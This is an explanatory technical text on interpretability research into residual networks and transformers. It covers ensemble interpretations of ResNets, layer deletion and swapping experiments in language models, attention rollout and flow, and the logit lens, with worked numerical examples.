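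They present the theorem as verifying the ensemble perspective. That is too strong for an ordinary ResNet, because λ is 1, so the higher terms may not be small, and because a Taylor expansion fails across the kink in a ReLU. With an input of 3 and a first-block output of −2, the expansion happens to give the correct answer, 2. If the first block's output is −4, the second block receives −1 and adds nothing, so the network computes −1, while the expansion gives 3 − 4 + 3 − 4 = −2.

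The theorem is more convincing as an account of why very deep networks need some control on the size of their blocks. With so many terms, the output can become too large as depth increases. In Dherin and Munn's tests on CIFAR-10, 100-layer networks with λ = 1 and no normalisation failed to train. Setting λ to 1/√n gave 89.0% accuracy at that depth, the same as with batch normalisation.

### What kind of ensemble

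The first version of Veit and colleagues' paper had a bolder title, *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). In its abstract, they proposed "multiplicity", the number of paths, as a third dimension of networks alongside width and depth. Reviewer 1 objected that the paper never defined an ensemble and suggested weakening the claim to "behave like exponential ensembles". The published title has "behave like" and drops "exponential", and Veit and colleagues thank the reviewers in the acknowledgements for suggesting it.

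The weaker claim is that a ResNet's performance falls gradually as one removes blocks, and that almost no single block is indispensable. An ordinary ensemble averages the predictions of complete models that were trained separately, each of which can do the task alone. The paths of a ResNet share their weights and learn together, as Reviewer 5 pointed out. Veit and colleagues also did not run any individual path forward as a classifier, and measured only gradients on individual paths.

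Reviewer 6 offered a simpler explanation of the deletion results. Each block's output may be small compared with the accumulated sum, so removing one block changes little. The reviewer reported confirming this in experiments on deep ResNets. The reviewer also pointed out that an ensemble could be an "echo chamber" in which every member votes the same way, and saw nothing in the experiments that excluded this. Greff and colleagues asked how a layer could still work with input from a different set of earlier layers if a ResNet averages many sub-networks. They answered that blocks iteratively refine estimates of the same features, so a block can use an estimate that is slightly less refined.

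These explanations are compatible. Small updates explain why deleting one block does little damage, and shared features explain why the next block can still use its input. Neither explanation requires exponentially many paths to act as an ensemble.

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tried to support the ensemble view by building networks that put several residual functions side by side in each block and add all their outputs to the state. This increases the number of paths without adding depth. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error rate of 6.42%, while two 110-layer ResNets with about the same number of parameters had 6.61% and 6.37%. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%. In a second set of experiments, a 30-layer network with four functions per block did slightly better than a 110-layer ResNet (5.89%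 against 6.02%), but an 8-layer one did clearly worse than a 24-layer ResNet (9.28% against 7.75%).

These results show that width can replace a lot of depth, up to a point, but they are poor evidence that the number of paths matters. A path through a block with k parallel functions can go through only one of them or skip them all, which gives k + 1 options. Abdi and Nahavandi count 2ᵏ because each function can be on or off. With two convolutions per function, their 14-layer network has six blocks of ten functions, which gives 11⁶ paths, or about 1.8 million. The 110-layer ResNet has 18 quadrillion paths and is no more accurate.

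### Deletion in language models

Transformer blocks also add to a running state, so researchers can run the same tests on language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports deleting single layers from transformers, which to its authors' knowledge nobody had done before. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, almost imperceptibly. The claim to be first is doubtful, since *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier layer removals in BERT-style models and in transformers for images.

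Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on a million tokens of text. Except when the deleted layer was at either end of the network, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues think this layer works as an extension of the embedding, so deleting it gives the later layers input unlike any they received in training. Citing Veit and colleagues, they suggest that models tolerate the loss of a middle layer partly because they contain ensembles of shallow sub-networks, but they did not test this hypothesis against the alternatives.

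Some models are not very robust to bypassing a single block. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, studied models with released training snapshots, bypassing each block except the first and last, one at a time. At the end of training, bypassing one block of OLMo-2 7B changed its top prediction for the next token 13% of the time on average. For Pythia-160M, which has only 12 blocks, the figure was 37%, up from 29% early in training.

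Tao and colleagues also tested something close to Reviewer 6's explanation. In Pythia-160M, the size of the deleted update relative to the state grew from 0.39 to 0.59 over training. When they disturbed the early and late models by the same relative amount, the late model's output changed slightly less on average. Deletions therefore had a growing effect because the updates got larger, not because later layers became more sensitive. The balance between these two factors was different in OLMo-2 7B, so this is not a general rule.

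### Swapping, shuffling and running layers in parallel

In Lad and colleagues' tests, swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less damage than deleting one. The algebra of residual blocks makes this likely whenever updates are small. If block A comes before block B, the state after both is x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)). In the other order it is x + B(x) + A(x + B(x)). Both are approximately x + A(x) + B(x), so swapping changes only how each block responds to the other's update, while deleting a block removes its whole update.

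Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, makes a similar argument and compares swapping with a third operation, in which one layer's weights overwrite another's. In every model he tested, swapping disturbed the output no more than overwriting did, so two layers can tolerate a change of order without being substitutes for each other. The difference can matter when removing redundant layers to shrink a model. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen by the overwriting test did several times as much damage as removing layers chosen by the swap test, while in Llama-3.1-8B the two tests did equally well.

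Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged stretches of middle layers in two language models, Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They left the outer layers alone and did not retrain Llama2. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order reduced scores gradually and did less harm than skipping them. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did the most harm and quickly reduced scores to the level of guessing. This suggests that the middle layers do not all do the same job, at least in these models, because copies of one layer should have worked if they did.

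Sun and colleagues tested the ensemble idea most directly by running the middle layers side by side. Each layer received the same early state, and the final layers received the average of their outputs. This removes every path that enters two or more of the middle layers. Scores on most benchmarks again declined gradually, but scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, collapsed. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of the layers than other tasks do. Long paths through the middle of the network therefore matter for some tasks, regardless of how much of the gradient they carried in an image classifier.

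Feeding the averaged output back through the same parallel layers several times improved the results, and the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have written the input they depend on. Another explanation is that averaging M layers divides each layer's update by M, and about M repetitions restore its original size.

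### Dependence between layers

Deletion experiments usually measure only the final output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) also measured how much skipping one layer changes each later layer's contribution, which comes closer to Veit and colleagues' original question of whether paths depend on one another. In Llama 3.1 70B, tested on ten GSM8K problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the network substantially changed the contributions of later layers, while skipping one in the second half barely did. The second-half layers were just as important for the current prediction, but they had almost no effect on the model's computations at later tokens.

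The layers in the second half of the model therefore seem to adjust the same prediction fairly independently, which is close to what "ensemble-like" should mean. The first half doesn't fit that description because its layers build on one another. Ten problems are a small sample, but Csordás and colleagues also report their main results for other Llama and Qwen models.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for evidence that layers act as an ensemble in how prediction loss falls with depth. If each of L layers makes a similar estimate with an independent error, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√L. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the avoidable part of the loss should shrink as 1/L. They fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models and found that the depth-dependent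 part of the loss falls as L^(−1.2 ± 0.3). They also found that most middle layers change the state by similarly small amounts, which get smaller in deeper models.

A rival account, in which layers follow a smooth trajectory in small steps, predicts an exponent of 3 once training has converged, but also gives about 1 before then. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously rule out other mechanisms. They also allow that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging only within each group. This would fit the findings that copying the centre layer damages the model and that performance on mathematics is sensitive to layer order. Their ensemble is made up of the layers themselves, so its size grows in proportion to depth, as Wu and colleagues had argued in 2016, and the calculation does not use the 2ⁿ paths.

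## Tracing information through attention weights (2020)

The paths that Veit and colleagues counted differ only in which blocks they go through. In a transformer, a path can also change position at each attention head. Language model researchers had a practical reason to trace these changes, because they often presented attention patterns as explanations of what information a model had used, but one layer's pattern does not show which input words contributed to a vector later in the network.

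Suppose an attention head in layer 5 at "sat" puts most of its weight on "cat". The weight shows that the head copied from that position, but the four earlier layers of attention have already added information from other words to the vector at "cat". The head may therefore have copied information about any of those words.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace experimented on text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM. They found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of leaving the word out, and that very different weights could lead to almost the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first finding but objected to the second, because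 Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without training a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

Transformers have many attention layers, which makes the problem worse. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that different attention weights can give exactly the same head output when the number of input tokens exceeds the length of the head's value vectors (64 in BERT-base) by at least two. For example, if three tokens have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2, weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ give the same output, 1, as three equal weights.

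Brunner and colleagues also measured how much BERT's vectors mix information from different tokens. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token affects each later vector, then calculated each token's share of the total. A token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share in 30% of cases. A linear map could still recover the original token from 93% of the final vectors. But an attention weight in a late layer connects two mixtures of tokens, so tracing it back to the input takes further calculation.

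### Rollout and flow

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace information through attention weights. Both treat the transformer as a graph with one node for each position at each layer. The edges between neighbouring layers carry the attention weights, averaged over the heads.

Attention weights alone would leave out the residual connection, so Abnar and Zuidema gave it an explicit place in the graph. If V is the list of vectors at one layer and W is the averaged attention pattern, they write the next layer as V + WV, or (I + W)V, where I is the identity matrix. The rows of I + W sum to two, so they halve it:

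A = ½W + ½I

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices across layers. It treats each edge's weight as the proportion of information that passes along that edge. The weight of a path is the product of its edges' weights, and the total for an input token is the sum over all the paths from it.

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. For each input token, a standard algorithm finds the largest flow the graph could carry between that token and a chosen later vector. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge. Adding up the capacities of all the paths can overstate the total flow, because several paths may share an edge and together exceed its capacity.

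In an example with two tokens and two identical layers, the first token attends only to itself, while the second gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token and 0.2 to itself. Rollout adds the identity matrix to the attention matrix and halves the result, so the second token's row becomes 0.4 and 0.6. Information from the first token can reach the second token's final vector by two paths. It can stay at the first position in the first layer and move in the second, with weight 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, or move in the first layer and then stay, with weight 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Rollout adds these weights, giving the first token 0.64 and the second 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

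For flow, the path that moves in the second layer can carry 0.4, and the path that moves in the first layer can also carry 0.4, the capacity of its narrowest edge. The two paths share no edges, so the first token's flow is 0.8. The second token's only path can carry 0.6. These flows sum to more than one because the algorithm computes each token's flow separately, with the network's full capacity available each time.

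| Method | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights multiplied without residual connections | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Maximum flow | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Maximum flow, rescaled to sum to one | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Without the residual connections, the second token almost disappears from its own vector after two layers.

Rollout also contains the path expansion of claim 3. Multiplying out two layers gives

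¼(I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁)

with one term for each of the four paths. In the example, the terms assign the first token 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.96, and a quarter of their sum is 0.64. Abnar and Zuidema did not sort the paths by layer in this way, but they did describe rollout as a sum over all paths. Their identity matrix also captures part of claim 1, since it carries earlier content forward unchanged. They tracked only proportions, however, and did not write the final vector as a sum of the layers' outputs.

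The expansion is exact because the attention patterns are fixed numbers, so there is none of the nonlinearity that complicates the paths of a ResNet. But the model it expands is much simpler than the transformer.

### The 2020 experiments

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key" rather than "cabinets". The model had six layers, each with eight attention heads, and a width of 128. It used GPT-2's blocks without the mask that hides later tokens, and predicted from the final vector of an added CLS token. It was right 96% of the time.

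They compared the attention scores for CLS with two other measures of each word's importance. "Blank-out" replaces one word at a time with an unknown-word marker and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The other is the gradient with respect to the word's input vector. The table gives the average Spearman correlation over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated.

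| Comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out, layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Blank-out, layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Blank-out, layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, layer 1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gradients, layer 6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow both agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents a single word, does almost as well as rollout over all six layers, and would have been enough for ranking the words. Abnar and Zuidema judge flow more reliable than rollout. The gradients and the middle layers support this, but blank-out in the last layer doesn't. The correlations also varied widely between sentences.

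The results were much weaker for a larger model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that was trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On 100 examples, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Most of the evidence that the methods identify important words therefore came from one small model.

Flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the amount grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so an input twice as long takes sixteen times as much. In *ATMAN* (2023), Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues dismiss flow as unfeasible to compute and add that rollout, though efficient, often highlights irrelevant tokens.

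### What attention weights leave out

Rollout uses only the attention patterns from the trained network. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes it as a simplification that keeps attention and residual connections and ignores the rest of the model.

Much of what rollout leaves out is in the value and output matrices. Without them, it treats every head as copying the whole vector unchanged. Rollout also omits the feed-forward layers, which don't move information between tokens but can amplify or cancel information that attention has moved. It can't represent cancellation because its weights are never negative.

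Averaging the heads loses further information. If two layers have eight heads each, the product of their averages gives equal weight to all 64 pairs of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. In the transformer, a later head may read what one earlier head wrote but not what another wrote. Abnar and Zuidema show in an appendix how to apply rollout to a single head, but this still merges all the heads in the layers below. The 2021 framework keeps the product for each pair separate, as a virtual head.

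For these reasons, rollout did not anticipate claim 2, in which layers communicate by writing to and reading from a shared stream. It did not anticipate claim 4 either, because it stops at a hidden vector, before the vocabulary scores. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that in an image classifier, rollout gives the same map whichever class has the highest score. GAE, a later variant, makes the result depend on the output by weighting each attention map with its positive gradients before multiplying the maps.

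The 2026 paper on visual inspection also describes rollout as accumulating attention matrices "through the residual stream", but Abnar and Zuidema wrote only of residual connections. A reader who learned about their method from such a description could easily think they had developed more of the 2021 view than they had.

### Weighting by the size of what moves

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, put the value and output matrices back into the analysis. They wrote a head's output at position i as

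yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the vector from position j after both matrices and a bias, b_V, have been applied. They measured the contribution of position j by the length of αᵢⱼf(xⱼ). If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to a token whose transformed vector has length 1, and 0.2 to one whose transformed vector has length 6, the contributions are 0.8 and 1.2, so the token with less weight contributes more.

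Many heads in BERT put large weights on [SEP], a marker that separates passages, and earlier researchers had suggested that a head does this when it has nothing useful to copy. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and found that the transformed vectors of [SEP] were short. They tended to be shorter where the weights were larger, with a correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended strongly to [SEP] copied little from it. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, though the attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

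They used the same measure to match source words with their translations in a German–English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with vector lengths and 29.8% with attention weights. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) reports a similar benefit for rollout in a model that estimates heart rate from video. Reweighting each token by how much the value projection enlarges or shrinks it raised the median share of the rollout map that fell on skin from 0.57 to 0.68. A map that covers more skin is more plausible, but it may not reflect what the model used.

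The equation for yᵢ contains much of claim 5. The weight α determines which positions a head attends to, and f, which combines the value and output matrices into one map, determines what information it moves. According to an appendix, a layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues credit Kobayashi and colleagues. But the 2020 analysis did not combine the query and key matrices in the same way, and it measured each contribution only by its length, which leaves out direction. Two long vectors can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector has no effect on a later layer whose matrices map its direction to zero.

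### How much the residual connection preserves

Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer of every model. This weighting treats the attention layer's output as if it were the same size as the vector it is added to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested this assumption in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (September 2021), three months before the Anthropic paper appeared.

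They split the output of an attention block into two vectors, one containing everything that came from other positions and the other containing what came from the same position, through the residual connection and that position's attention to itself. They defined the mixing ratio as the length of the first vector divided by the sum of the two lengths. The split is exact despite layer normalisation because they treated its divisor as fixed for each input, much as Elhage and colleagues do.

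The table shows the average mixing ratio on Wikipedia text, depending on which parts of the block the calculation includes.

| Calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights with rollout's half for the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, attention alone | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
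| Vector lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By this measure, rollout overstates mixing in these models by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Attention typically adds a much smaller vector than the one already there, and the learned scale in layer normalisation shrinks attention's share a little more. If we read the ratio as the chance that a path changes position at each of BERT-base's 12 layers, the average path moves about six times under rollout and about twice under the measured ratio.

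The difference can change which token ranks first. In the two-token example, the second token takes 40% of its content from the first in each layer, according to rollout. If it took 18.8% instead, about 66% (0.812²) of its final vector would come from itself and 34% from the first token, reversing rollout's order.

Changing the half to another constant would not solve the problem, because the ratio varies. Across tokens and layers in BERT-base, it ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. It was higher in early layers than in late ones. The average was 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

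These figures seem to conflict with those of Brunner and colleagues, who found that a token supplies less than a third of its own vector after one layer. Much of the gap may come from how each group measures context. Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of the other tokens' separate effects. Kobayashi and colleagues first add the other tokens' vectors, which lets them partly cancel, and then measure the length of the result. Brunner and colleagues' gradients also pass through the feed-forward layer, which Kobayashi and colleagues leave out. The share of a vector that comes from context therefore depends on how it is measured. The 2021 study covered only BERT-style models with normalisation after each addition, so its percentages may not apply to GPT-style models.

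### Contraction with depth

Researchers still use rollout. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names it as one of two standard methods for attributing a transformer's output to its inputs. Recent mathematical work has clarified what rollout's numbers mean in deep models.

Each row of a rollout matrix contains non-negative weights that sum to one, so one can read the matrix as the probabilities of moving between states in a Markov chain. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) applies this reading to individual attention matrices. Multiplying more such matrices together usually makes the rows of the product more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua measured how quickly this happens in rollout in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (July 2026).

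They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of a matrix's two most different rows. It is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if two rows share no weight. In the two-token example, the rows for one layer are (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), so the coefficient is 0.6. For two layers it is 0.36, and for ten it would be 0.006. Rollout would then attribute 99.4% of the second token's final vector to the first token.

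Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, using one token per measurement. The coefficient fell from 0.17 at 3 layers to 0.0000015 at 20, so under rollout, every final vector in the deepest model draws on the inputs in almost exactly the same proportions. The models' accuracy barely changed with depth. Biccari and colleagues stress that the result describes rollout and not the model's actual vectors, which also depend on everything rollout omits.

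The half-and-half assumption appears to cause most of this contraction. If every position had the same attention weights, the rows of ½W + ½I would differ only through the identity matrix, and each layer would exactly halve the coefficient. Twenty halvings give 0.00000095, and at every depth the measured coefficient is less than twice the value given by halving alone. With 81% of the weight on the identity, close to the BERT-base average, 20 layers would leave a coefficient of about 0.015, roughly ten thousand times the measured value. Using a measured residual weight could therefore greatly change the conclusion about how fast the rows converge.

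Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout's ranking of the 72 measurements with that of a gradient-based attribution method. On average, the two rankings shared between half and about three quarters of their top six measurements, depending on depth, but the full rankings were almost uncorrelated. Rollout profiles were less uniform in trained models than in untrained ones, so training leaves some trace in the weights. This does not show that the highly ranked measurements matter for the prediction.

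Their theory includes an upper bound on each layer's coefficient, (1 + κ)/2, where κ is the coefficient of the attention pattern before the identity is added. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, showed that this bound is exact if and only if, for some pair of tokens with the most different rows, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. If two tokens attend entirely to each other, κ and the bound are both 1, but averaging with the identity turns both rows into (½, ½), so the true coefficient is 0.

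In a real transformer, the two vectors in this case would become x₁ + f(x₂) and x₂ + f(x₁), which generally remain different. Rollout's model of the residual connection replaces f with an exact copy, so it wrongly makes the tokens indistinguishable after one layer.

Rola found that the condition held among ordinary words and image patches for almost every input and layer in the language models RoBERTa and DistilBERT and in the image model DINOv2. It held in only 11% to 44% of cases in a transformer for tabular data, the type of data Biccari and colleagues studied.

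### Early tokens in language models

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models in which every token can attend to every other. They warned that both methods would be biased towards the start of the text in a decoder, where tokens cannot attend to later ones, and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, confirmed the bias in four language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They replaced individual words in a prompt and measured how much the model's support for its answer changed. The prompts included simple look-up tasks and questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout also mostly followed position, and its correlations with closeness to the answer ranged from −0.91 to −0.54. The measured effect of replacing a word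 barely depended on its position.

The cause is that the number of routes grows rapidly with distance. In a 28-layer decoder, the token immediately before the answer position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Each route from the distant token may be very weak, but rollout adds them all up.

Jin and colleagues therefore score each token by its single best route. They treat the reciprocal of each edge's weight as an electrical resistance, add the resistances along a route, and choose the route with the lowest total. In the two-token example, the best route from the first token has a resistance of 1/1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5, and the best route from the second has 1/0.6 + 1/0.6 = 3.33. This ranks the second token slightly higher, although rollout gives it little more than half the first token's score.

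Their method correlated with the replacement effects at 0.52 to 0.68 and beat rollout and flow in every planned comparison. These comparisons used rollout and flow without the correction that Abnar and Zuidema had recommended for decoders, so they do not show how well the corrected versions would do.

Jin and colleagues explain these results by writing that if attention were held fixed, influence would be linear and would equal the sum over routes that rollout computes. Even in an attention-only model, the sum over paths equals rollout only if every head copies vectors unchanged and the residual connection gets exactly half the weight. In the 2021 framework, each path also includes the value and output matrices of the heads it passes through. Those matrices can reduce a path's contribution to zero or make it negative, so many routes need not add up to a large influence.

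## The logit lens (2020)

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in August 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This simple method turns each vector between GPT-2's layers into a next-token prediction, as if the vector had come from the last layer. Attention rollout estimates how much each input token contributed to such a vector, but it doesn't show what the model would predict from it.

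### A prediction at every layer

If x_ℓ is the residual stream at some position after block ℓ, and W_U is the unembedding, the prediction is

lens(x_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(x_ℓ))

The final vector equals x_ℓ plus the updates from all later blocks. As Belrose and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens sets those updates to zero. In effect it deletes every remaining block at once, which is much harsher than deleting a single block, a change language models mostly tolerate. After the last block, no blocks remain to delete, so the lens gives the model's actual output. In the 2020 plots, nostalgebraist normalised each vector but left out the learned scale and offset. Later versions apply the final normalisation in full.

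The two-dimensional transformer from the worked example, which has no normalisation, gives these readings for "mat", "dog" and "ran":

| Stream after | Vector | mat | dog | ran | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1.5 bits |
| Attention head | (2, 2) | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0.25 bits |
| Feed-forward neuron | (1, 3) | 73% | 0.5% | 27% | 0 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the last column measures how far each prediction is from the final one. It takes the logarithm of each token's final probability divided by its probability in the other prediction, then averages these values using the final probabilities as weights. It is zero when the two predictions are identical.

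Each row shows the logits for the running total, whereas the earlier table multiplied each piece of the stream by the unembedding separately. In this model, subtracting one row's logits from the next row's gives the contribution of the piece added between them. The logit lens is therefore close to claim 4, but the 2020 post presented only the totals after each block.

### What GPT-2's layers predicted

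The main example in the post used the largest GPT-2, with 48 blocks and a width of 1,600, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. A grid showed the top token at each position for every second layer. After "an aut", the top token in earlier layers was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and it later changed to the correct "oregressive". The lens shows how the model reaches its own prediction, which can be wrong. After "175", the top token began as "million" and ended as a comma, although the correct token was "billion".

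Another example tested copying. The first sentence of the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and gave one meaning of the word. The second sentence broke off after "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. The vector at the final "say" went through these stages:

1. Before the first block, the vector is the embedding of "say". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens returns nearly the input token itself.
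2. After the first block, the decoded distribution typically looks more like the final prediction than like the input.
3. Through most of the remaining blocks, "plasma" ranks far from the top.
4. In the very last layers, "plasma" rises to first place.

Nostalgebraist was surprised that the answer appeared so late, because the text repeats "when people say" word for word and a simple rule for continuing repetitions would have produced it.

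The post also measured the rank that each layer gave to the model's eventual top token, and each layer's KL divergence from the final prediction. By both measures, predictions usually settled gradually. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes words of the right type. By the middle of the network, the eventual answer was often among the top few candidates, and later layers adjusted their order. The author compared this to Universal Transformers, an earlier design that repeatedly refines a guess. The post does not mention the similar findings on ResNets by Jastrzębski and colleagues.

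### The disappearing input

The input token seemed to vanish after one block, though the author had expected the layers to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output.

In nostalgebraist's view, two facts explained the gradual part. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream unchanged, which tends to keep all layers in the same basis. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours spreading a change over many layers. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1² = 1. If ten layers each make a tenth of the change, the total penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. This calculation assumes that a layer's output grows in proportion to its weights, and nostalgebraist did not test the explanation. The explanation also makes the sudden loss of the input harder to understand.

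Part of the jump came from how it was measured. In the comments, a reader, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance and suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. The author did so in an addendum and still found a jump after the first block, but a much smaller one. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

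The size of the original jump is also weak evidence that the first block had formed a prediction. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary is never more than log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, from the final prediction. The post's colour scale stopped at 30, and the largest values were far above it. The first block could have caused much of the drop by erasing the model's near-certainty about the input token, without predicting the next one.

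Another commenter argued that the jump is natural because the embedding predicts from a single word, while the first block can draw on hundreds. But in GPT-2 the embedding decodes to the input token, not to a guess at the next one. Because the matrix is shared, any of the input token's embedding left in the final vector would raise the score for repeating that token, which is rarely the right prediction. The model must therefore cancel the input at some point, but this doesn't explain why it does so in the first block.

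GPT-2 preserved some input tokens more than others. At its first appearance in the copying example, "plasma" kept a strikingly high rank in later layers. The author guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract didn't fit this pattern. A low rank in the lens also doesn't prove that information is gone, since Brunner and colleagues had recovered most input tokens from BERT's final vectors with a linear map trained to do this.

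### Probes, early exits and BERT's output layer

Such a trained map is called a probe, and probes were the usual tool for reading intermediate layers before 2020. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's vectors. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions* (2019), van Aken and Löser probed every layer of a BERT model and found phases that resembled the steps of older language-processing systems.

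A probe learns which directions to read, so its success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. The logit lens needs no training and reads only the directions the model itself uses for output. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, therefore treats a correct lens reading as more informative than high probe accuracy, which is often easy to achieve. When the lens reading is incorrect, another method might still be able to decode the answer from that layer.

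Early-exit networks also take predictions from intermediate layers, but they do this to save computation. DeeBERT (2020) and the later CALM stop at an early layer when an input is easy. Belrose and colleagues note that these methods require changes to training, so researchers can't use them to study an existing model.

The closest precursor, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers* by Kao, Wu and colleagues, appeared in January 2020, seven months before the post. It applied BERT's own output layer to earlier layers without further training. This recovered over 80% of the input tokens from most intermediate layers of most models, though BERT-large was an exception. Given the input "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements.", the output layer reconstructed the sentence perfectly from layer 8, but it produced "it was s a bittersweet" from layer 3 and changed "bittersweet" to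 "sadseet" at the final layer.

A later commenter on the LessWrong post found this paper and called its technique essentially the same. In the post, nostalgebraist had written that they hadn't seen the observation elsewhere, and nothing in the post suggests otherwise. The two experiments also differed in what they could show. BERT learns to restore the token at each position, so when the text has no masked words, the correct output is identical to the input. High accuracy therefore can't show whether a layer preserves the input or forms a prediction. GPT-2 predicts the next token, so nostalgebraist could tell the two apart.

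### A shared space without a guarantee

The logit lens works when intermediate vectors use roughly the same directions as the final one. If a block adds a vector that favours "plasma", the residual connection carries that vector forward, so the final vector also favours "plasma" unless a later block cancels the addition or adds something larger.

The training objective doesn't require this, because it depends only on the final prediction. An early block can write information in directions that the unembedding ignores or decodes incorrectly, as long as later blocks convert it. The post describes an extreme case in which each layer rotates the vector before doing anything else. The model could compute the same outputs, but the lens would produce nonsense. Kao and colleagues similarly concluded that residual connections and layer normalisation aren't enough to make intermediate layers decodable.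 BERT-base and BERT-large have both features, but their intermediate layers differed greatly in how well the output layer could decode them.

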